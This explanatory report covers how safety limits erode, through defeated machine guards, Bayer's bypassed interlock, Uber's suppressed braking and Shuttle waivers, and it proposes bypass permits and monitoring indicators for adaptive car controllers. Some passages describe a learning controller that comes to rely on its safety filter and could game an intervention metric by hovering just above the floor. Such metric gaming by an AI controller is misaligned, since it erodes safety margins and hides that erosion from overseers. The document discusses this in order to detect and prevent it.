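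Tolerance probably explains some of this difference, but the figures can't show how much. Small companies tolerated the practice more and had more defeated machines, perhaps because they own older equipment or have no full-time safety staff. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts injuries from the practice at about 10,000 a year in Germany.

### A delay built into Uber's test car

Developers can also relax a protection in the design, so that nobody has to ask for a waiver or switch anything off. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two protections that Uber had weakened.

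Uber deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) quotes Uber's explanation that this would "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports another reason, that the Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

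Uber's own software had a feature called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second so that a false alarm would not cause an extreme manoeuvre. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it was designed not to use emergency braking to soften the impact and relied on the human operator.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her correctly. Whenever its classification changed, it treated her as a new object and lost track of her path. About 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that it needed to brake hard. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

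By a rough calculation, if the car had braked immediately, it would have hit her at about 20 mph, with roughly a quarter of the energy of the actual impact, and she might have survived. This assumes that the car was travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) and was 1.3 seconds, or about 26 metres, away from her, and that the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed the car at 8 m/s².

The one-second delay lengthened the car's response time, as waiting for a second sensor reading does. At 45 mph with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 35 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 33 mph or less. Uber could have kept its safety margin by testing at the lower speed.

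Instead, Uber relied on the operator as the compensating measure, the substitute for the protection it had removed. She was looking at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a system usually works. Uber had made complacency worse by cutting the crew in each car from two to one. After the crash, it made the Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving, so engineers could evidently solve any interference.

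### Why people approve the exception

At Bayer, in the German factories and at Uber, the protection interrupted useful work when nothing was obviously wrong. Pressure to continue could arise without an explicit order. Bayer's managers had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running down, demand was high and many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week.

Approval usually rested with people who would have paid for stopping. The Shuttle manager who could lift the constraint was responsible for the booster project, and at Bayer the operating team decided when to start. A simple model shows why this matters. If $S$ is the cost of stopping, $p$ the probability of an accident, $H$ its total harm and $s$ the share of that harm that the approver would bear, a self-interested approver carries on when

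$$S > s\,p\,H$$

Suppose stopping costs $1 million, and carrying on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would do $3 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 million, so the company should stop. But an approver who would bear only a tenth of the harm compares $1 million with $300,000 and carries on.

The approver's estimate of $p$ also falls with every exception that ends well. In the 2006 German study, operators rated the danger of their own machines with defeated safeguards at 2.53 on a scale of 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated the same machines at 4.23. Over 80% of these operators said they did not feel unsafe, so most were not knowingly taking a risk. Warning posters are therefore unlikely to change much, but giving somebody else the decision changes both $S$ and $s$.

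### Permits that limit a bypass

A bypass permit is a written authorisation to disable one protective function for a stated reason and period. For Bayer's heater, a useful permit might have contained the following:

- **Scope:** the operator may open the feed valve at 125°C instead of 135°C, and the interlock still blocks anything colder.
- **Cause:** the heater reaches only 130°C, and the plant has ordered a replacement for a stated date.
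- **Compensating measures:** a second person confirms that the solvent is at the right level and circulating, and that a laboratory sample contains less than 0.5% methomyl.
- **Approval:** a process safety engineer who does not report to the production unit signs it.
- **Expiry:** the control system restores the 135°C setpoint after 12 hours, without anyone having to remember.

On the night of the explosion, the vessel would have failed the temperature, level and circulation conditions, and nobody had taken a sample. The evidence for permits comes mainly from investigations like this one, which show what went wrong without effective control but are weaker evidence than a comparison of similar plants with and without permits. People can also start signing permits without reading them, especially if a plant issues dozens a week.

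Compensating measures deserve the most suspicion, because they often consist of asking a person to pay attention. An alert person who misses one hazard in ten is a poor replacement for an interlock that fails once in 100 demands. Reducing the hazard, for example by running the machine slower or feeding in less material, works better because it still helps when nobody is watching.

The Columbia board recommended that an independent engineering authority take charge of all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board's model was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where project managers need approval from both the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance before they can adapt a requirement.

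The board's best figure in support of independent review was that Air Force launches verified by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups also differed in their rockets and budgets, so independent review may explain only part of the gap. Reviewers need financial independence too. NASA's Shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who oversaw it, which gave them a reason not to challenge it.

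### Expiry dates and public counts

Automatic expiry stops old permissions from piling up, as long as renewal is not automatic too. If a company grants $a$ new waivers a year and renews a share $r$ of the existing ones at each annual review, the number in force settles at

$$N = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

A company that grants 100 new waivers a year and renews half of its existing waivers each year eventually has 200 in force. If it renews 80%, it has 500, and if it renews 95%, it has 2,000. Challenger's launch constraint is the extreme case. It applied to each flight separately, so each waiver effectively expired after one launch, but the same manager renewed it every time. Expiry works only if renewal requires new evidence and, after the first or second renewal, a more senior or more independent approver.

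Publishing the number of waivers puts outside pressure on a company to close them. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports that Florida Today counted 1,672 waivers of accepted flaws in critical systems on Columbia's last flight, about twice as many as when Challenger was lost. The newspaper used a narrower definition than the accident board did. In the two years after the Columbia accident, NASA cut its total from nearly 6,000 waivers of all kinds to about 500.

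The 90% cut in Shuttle waivers made the list usable, because a reviewer checking one a day could now finish it in two years instead of 24. It did not make the Shuttle 90% safer, since many of the deleted waivers duplicated others or covered parts that no longer flew. Publishing only the total also encourages people to merge several waivers into one, so a company should also report the age of its oldest waiver and the share renewed.

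### Removing the reason for the bypass

The German figures suggest that people are less likely to defeat a safeguard that does not get in their way. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors with switches. Only 14.9% said the same about protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam and do not block the view. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, so convenience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

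For set-up work, a manufacturer can provide a mode in which the machine moves slowly and only while the operator holds down a button. Many operators defeated the guard so they could watch the tool, and this mode lets them do that with the guard open. Buyers can ask for it before they order, and involving operators at that stage costs little. In more than half of the 202 cases in the 2006 study, the company had ignored the operators' wishes when it bought the machine.

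Engineers can find out why a car's safety filter brakes when it shouldn't. If it brakes for steel bridges, a better radar or map may solve the problem, whereas delaying the brakes by one second would also delay them for pedestrians. A request to bypass a limit is a useful report of a fault. A company could require a repair order for every bypass permit, and refuse a third permit for the same cause until the repair is done. This rule seems sensible, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works.

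### When a regulator relaxes a limit on purpose

US nuclear plants must shut down or take other specified actions when they cannot meet certain conditions in their technical specifications. If this would do more harm than good, the NRC may choose not to enforce the requirement, according to its *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion*. For example, compliance might needlessly disturb the plant or require a test that is inappropriate for its current state. The process covers temporary, unanticipated noncompliance with NRC requirements.

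Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, one of them under repair, and its licence allows 72 hours to fix it. The repair will take 84. If the outside power supply fails once in 50 years on average, the chance of losing it during the extra 12 hours is about 1 in 36,000. If shutting down has a 1 in 2,000 chance of disturbing the grid enough to cut off that supply, then shutting down on time is about 18 times as likely as running for the extra 12 hours to leave the plant dependent on its one working generator. Real assessments include many more factors, but a comparison like this can justify a short extension.

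Several features keep the exception from becoming the new limit. Under NRC guidance from 2001, a notice of enforcement discretion does not change the plant's licence. The plant is still in violation, but the agency declines to enforce the licence requirement for a specified period. The agency must also consider enforcement action over whatever made the notice necessary, so poor maintenance can still bring a penalty. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules*, a plant requesting a notice must justify the safety basis for its request and evaluate the possible consequences.

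The NRC does not pay for the lost electricity, which makes it a better judge than the plant, though it still depends on the plant for much of its information. In 1994, the NRC also found that its staff were applying the policy unevenly and set up a team to review it. A company that copied the arrangement would need the same kind of audit, because an independent approver can also start approving requests routinely.

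### Emergencies

A safety floor with no exceptions can itself cause an accident. For example, a self-driving car might be stopped in a queue with its rear wheels on a railway crossing, while its safety filter prevents it from coming within 2 metres of the vehicle ahead. Closing the gap to half a metre would clear the track, but the filter keeps the car in the path of an approaching train.

Designers who foresee such a case can write it into the rule with its own fixed limit, such as half a metre at walking pace when the map shows a crossing behind. They will not foresee every case, so somebody also needs a way to override the floor. In nuclear regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, without asking the NRC first, when immediate action is needed to protect the public and no adequate way to do so within the rules is apparent. A licensed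 senior operator must approve the action, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour.

The same conditions would suit a car. Only the driver, not the learning controller, could override the minimum distance, by pressing the accelerator. The car would record the override and end it when the manoeuvre was over. The software should also exclude the episode from the data it uses to learn the driver's preferences. Otherwise, a single override to get off a railway crossing could teach it to stop closer to other cars.

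This objection justifies far fewer exceptions than people use it to defend. The Shuttle waivers, Bayer's bypassed interlocks and Uber's suppressed braking all began as ways to keep work going or avoid an annoyance, and all were in place before anyone was in danger. Emergency overrides should be rare enough that every use is investigated. If operators need one at most start-ups, either the limit or the equipment is wrong, and engineers should correct it and revalidate it as they would any other change.

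## Monitoring whether the limit is being eroded in operation

A car maker that counts only breaches of its minimum following gap will probably record zero every month, because the safety filter prevents them. The count rises only when the filter fails, and by then somebody may have been hurt. Meanwhile, the cars may have started following closer to the minimum and relying more on the filter. These invented figures, for a fleet with a minimum gap of 1.4 seconds, show what a count of breaches can miss.

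| Indicator | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Following time within 0.1 seconds of the floor | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Filter interventions per 1,000 hours of following | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Drivers using the shortest setting | 30% | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| Company test cars with the filter bypassed | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Age of the oldest bypass (days) | 10 | 40 | 131 | 223 |
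| Requests to lower the floor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The time spent near the floor shows where the controller now operates, and the intervention rate shows how often the filter is needed. Drivers at the shortest setting would probably choose a shorter one if they could. A bypassed car has no filter, and the bypass that was oldest in April was still in place in October. Requests to lower the floor come from people inside the company, who could end up changing it.

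Cars in use can log their margins every second, in the same bands that developers compare before a release. An average over several trips can hide the worst one. In simulations by Mo and colleagues, one passenger's motion sickness averaged 0.65 over four trips, below the score of 1 at which that passenger became very unhappy. But on one trip the score reached 1.08 and stayed above 1 for 7.75 seconds.

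Interventions and safety margins need to be measured separately, because interventions can become rarer while margins shrink. For a simulated passenger who wanted both speed and comfort, the supervisor changed 1.25% of commands when the passenger rarely got motion sick and 0.63% when the passenger got sick easily. Yet the lowest time to collision on each trip averaged 4.5 seconds in the first case and 3.8 in the second. With only four trips per case, this difference could be chance, but a manufacturer that tracked only the intervention rate would not see it.

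Someone also has to decide what counts as one intervention. That supervisor checked commands four times a second, so a two-second intervention would count as eight if each control step were counted. Counting each unbroken run of these steps as one event gives a better estimate of the demand rate.

### What a higher demand rate does to risk

Process engineers estimate how often a hazard will get past a protective function by multiplying two numbers:

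$$H = D \times P$$

Here $D$ is the demand rate and $P$ is the probability that the protection fails on demand. Suppose a plant's pressure reaches the shutdown setpoint once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100 demands. Then $H$ is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year, which is one accident in 1,000 years. If an optimiser then runs the plant closer to the setpoint and raises demands to two a year, $H$ becomes 0.02, or one accident in 50 years, even though the setpoint and the shutdown system haven't changed.

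At two demands a year, the calculation itself also needs correcting. IEC 61511 classes a protective function as low-demand only if demands come no more than once a year, as Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, explain. Above that rate, simple multiplication overstates the risk. A failure probability of 0.01 could describe a system that breaks down once in 50 years and has a full test every year, so that a fault stays hidden for six months on average. The fault causes an accident only if a demand arrives during that time, and a second demand on the same fault adds nothing. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives the corrected formula for a simple system without backup parts:

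$$H = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures and $T$ is the time between tests. The table uses 0.02 failures a year and annual tests.

| Demands per year | $D \times P$ (accidents per year) | King's formula (accidents per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.020 |

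The optimiser has therefore raised the accident rate about 13-fold instead of 20-fold, to one in 79 years. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, likewise found that the standard formula becomes much too pessimistic as demands increase. Even so, at ten demands a year, almost every failure of the shutdown system leads to an accident before the next test can find it.

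Suppose the company tolerates one accident in 1,000 years. At two demands a year, the shutdown system must then fail dangerously no more than about once in 1,000 years, one-twentieth of its current rate. IEC 61511 places that failure rate in safety integrity level 2. The standard requires a level 2 function with more than one demand a year to keep working after one hardware fault, so the plant would have to add backup equipment.

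Testing more often is another possible remedy, but it quickly becomes impractical as demands increase. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, a safety valve with two demands a year needed about four tests a year, and with 20 demands it needed 36. They note that so many tests would wear out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

A controller that has learned to rely on its safety filter, treating the floor as the normal operating point, loses most of the benefit of testing the filter. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year in one-hour trips, the filter fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours, and a self-test before each trip finds any failure. The fleet will have about 400 filter failures a year. If each car needs its filter once per 1,000 hours, then about once in five years a car in the fleet will need its filter after it has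 failed. If each car needs its filter once an hour, that will happen about 150 times a year. Emergency braking or the driver would prevent some of the crashes.

The effects of bypasses and extra demands multiply. If the plant's demand rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a year and 2% of demands arrive during a bypass, the failure probability rises from 1% to about 3%, and accidents become about six times as likely. Someone reviewing the two indicators separately might accept both changes, so calculating $H$ as well is worthwhile.

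Operating staff may know the real demand rate before it shows up on any dashboard. King describes an oil and gas project whose designers had expected a low demand rate on one protective function. Operators who had worked on similar plants for years estimated about 22 demands a year.

### Indicators in process plants

The best-known indicator scheme for refineries and chemical plants is *Recommended Practice 754* from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association. It sorts indicators into four tiers. A companion guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), uses the same tiers. The right-hand column suggests equivalents for a car's following gap.

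| Tier | In a plant | For a following gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fatal release, or a fire costing at least $100,000 | A crash with serious injuries |
| 2 | A recordable injury, or a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 | A minor crash |
| 3 | An excursion beyond a safe operating limit, or a demand on a safety system | A gap below the floor, or a filter intervention |
| 4 | Poor results in reviews of operating discipline and management systems | An overdue bypass, or repeated requests to lower the floor |

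A demand on a safety system counts in Tier 3 even when the system works perfectly. Tier 3 is therefore useful for spotting erosion, because a plant whose shutdown system works every time would otherwise report nothing.

Comparing plants is harder because CCPS considers Tier 3 indicators too specific to each site for benchmarking or industry-wide criteria, and API (2022) collects only Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in its industry survey. An outsider can therefore find out how often refineries have fires, but usually not whether their shutdown systems trip more often than they used to.

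For Tiers 1 and 2, CCPS divides the number of events by hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hours worked would be a poor denominator for demands on an automated plant, because if a new control system let the company halve its staff, the rate would double even though the equipment tripped no more often. Dividing by the plant's operating hours would avoid this.

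### Reporting rules for cars

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a supervising driver. The original version, published on EUR-Lex, requires the manufacturer to notify the approval authority as soon as practical about any safety-critical occurrence it learns of, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report the distance driven with the system, how often the system switched itself off and why, and how often it had to respond to a driver who had stopped paying attention.

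The yearly report also includes one good indicator of erosion, the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen maximum speed above the limit that the car has detected. However, 1 km/h over the limit counts the same as 40 over, and if the car reads a 30 zone as 50, distance driven with the maximum set to 48 is not counted. The report's list has no indicator for the following gap, although manufacturers and authorities can agree to add items. The share of following time at each gap setting would be an obvious choice.

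Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting for self-driving cars under UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on broader trends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry groups noted in May 2026 that the reporting thresholds rely on the triggers of the car's event data recorder, which saves data around a crash. A gradual shift toward the floor would not set off such a trigger, so it could show up only in the periodic reports. Draft guidance on the regulation includes templates for the periodic reports, whose contents will largely determine whether regulators can detect erosion.

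US incident reporting is moving toward serious events. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its reporting requirements with changes that would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants more context, including the miles driven with the system on. Nobody can judge a count of crashes or interventions without knowing how much driving produced it.

### What happens after an adaptive controller arrives

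No published study seems to have tracked these indicators in a real product from before an adaptive controller was switched on until well afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from simulations. Mo and colleagues tested their controller after each of its 32 updates, but they published intervention rates and times to collision only for the final version, so their results show differences between passengers but no trend over time.

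Regulators have noticed a similar gap. After China asked about the earlier versions of Regulation 171 and Norway echoed the question, the chair of the UN working party said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026, the task force responsible for the regulation was still asking for feedback from its use in practice.

Manufacturers could fill much of the gap with data they already hold. A company that records filter interventions could publish the monthly rate for the year before and the year after it introduced a learning controller, alongside the rate for similar cars that kept the old controller. Until a company does this, the claim that adaptive controllers erode safety margins in everyday use rests on theory, simulation and the behaviour of people in other industries. That evidence is enough to justify monitoring, since collecting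 the data costs little.

### Rules for acting on an indicator

An indicator needs a written level at which somebody has to act, and the company should choose that level before the controller goes into service. Otherwise, each rise will seem too small to matter.

For rare events, the level that triggers action can be based on the rate the designers assumed. If a plant's shutdown system faces an average of one demand every ten years, as assumed, the chance of two or more demands within two years is less than 2%. If the true rate is two a year, the chance is about 91%. A plant could therefore investigate every demand and reassess the whole shutdown function after a second demand within two years.

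For a car fleet, the rules might look like this. The levels are illustrative, and each company would have to set its own.

| Indicator | Normal | Review within a week | Tighten at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following time within 0.1 seconds of the floor | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Filter interventions per 1,000 hours | 1 | Above 1.5 or below 0.5 | 3 |
| Breaches that the filter should have prevented | 0 | | 1 |
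| Age of the oldest bypass | Under 7 days | 30 days | Past its expiry date |
| Requests to lower the floor for the same reason | 0 or 1 | 3 | |

With 1,000 cars following traffic for an hour a day, the company would expect about 30 interventions a month. Chance alone would push the number above 45 or below 15 in less than 1% of months. The lower threshold of 15 is included because a sudden fall may mean that somebody has loosened the filter or that it has stopped working.

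Each comparison needs a fixed baseline, as a relative limit does. If interventions rise by 10% a month, a rule with a threshold of 25% above the previous month will never trigger, but one with a threshold of 50% above the original level will trigger in the fifth month.

Anyone on duty should be able to tighten the limit without asking permission, and the software can do it automatically. For the fleet, tightening could mean going back to the previous controller or raising the floor from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds. The company has to test these steps in advance because tightening can do harm, as when an insulin pump withholds a dose that the user needs.

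Lowering the floor should require more authority than raising it. Only the independent engineers who approved the floor should be able to lower it, and only after revalidation. Neither the learning controller nor the team that gains from a shorter gap should be able to do so. Returning from a precautionary 1.6 to the original 1.4 should be easier, requiring one independent signature once someone has found the cause. If undoing a precaution took months, people on duty would hesitate to take one.

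A review can end in a repair, a tighter limit or a written explanation of why the change is harmless. Raising the review level should need the same approval as lowering the floor, since otherwise a team could respond to every alarm by changing the level that triggers it.

### Indicators that become targets

When people or software are rewarded for improving an indicator, the indicator may improve without any gain in safety, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a company promises its engineers a bonus for halving filter interventions. They could train the controller to keep a steady gap of 1.45 seconds, just above the floor. Interventions would fall because the gap rarely varied, but the cars would have less room than before when traffic ahead stopped suddenly. Penalising interventions in training can be useful, but it gives the software the same incentive.

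One protection is to pair indicators that are hard to game at the same time. In this example, the time spent within 0.1 seconds of the floor would rise sharply as interventions fell. The company should also keep at least one indicator, such as each trip's lowest time to collision, out of both the training objective and the bonus scheme.

Staff reports need different treatment from automatic logs. According to CCPS, companies that start a near-miss programme often see reports increase at first, which is a good sign because staff are noticing more. A target for fewer near misses would discourage those reports. Comparing staff reports with the logs helps show whether the plant or the reporting has changed. If the control system logged 40 demands in each of two quarters and staff reported 12 in the first and 30 in the second, staff had become better at reporting and the plant was no more dangerous.

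Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report every disengagement, which meant any time the software stopped driving or the test driver took over. A company could lower that number by testing on easier roads or by encouraging drivers to wait longer before stepping in. California later replaced the measure, partly because it counted too much. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted a narrower measure to avoid reporting large numbers of routine deactivations. The new one covers only cases where the test driver takes over in response to a system failure that affects the driving.

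The new measure should give a clearer picture of serious faults, but it depends more on how companies classify events. If a test driver brakes because the car is following too closely, but no part of the system has failed, the company may decide it has nothing to report. Somebody outside the development team could check such decisions by using raw records to recount the interventions in 50 random hours of driving each quarter and comparing the result with the dashboard. If the recount found 12 interventions and the dashboard showed 7, that would suggest the definition of an intervention had changed, even if nobody meant to change it.
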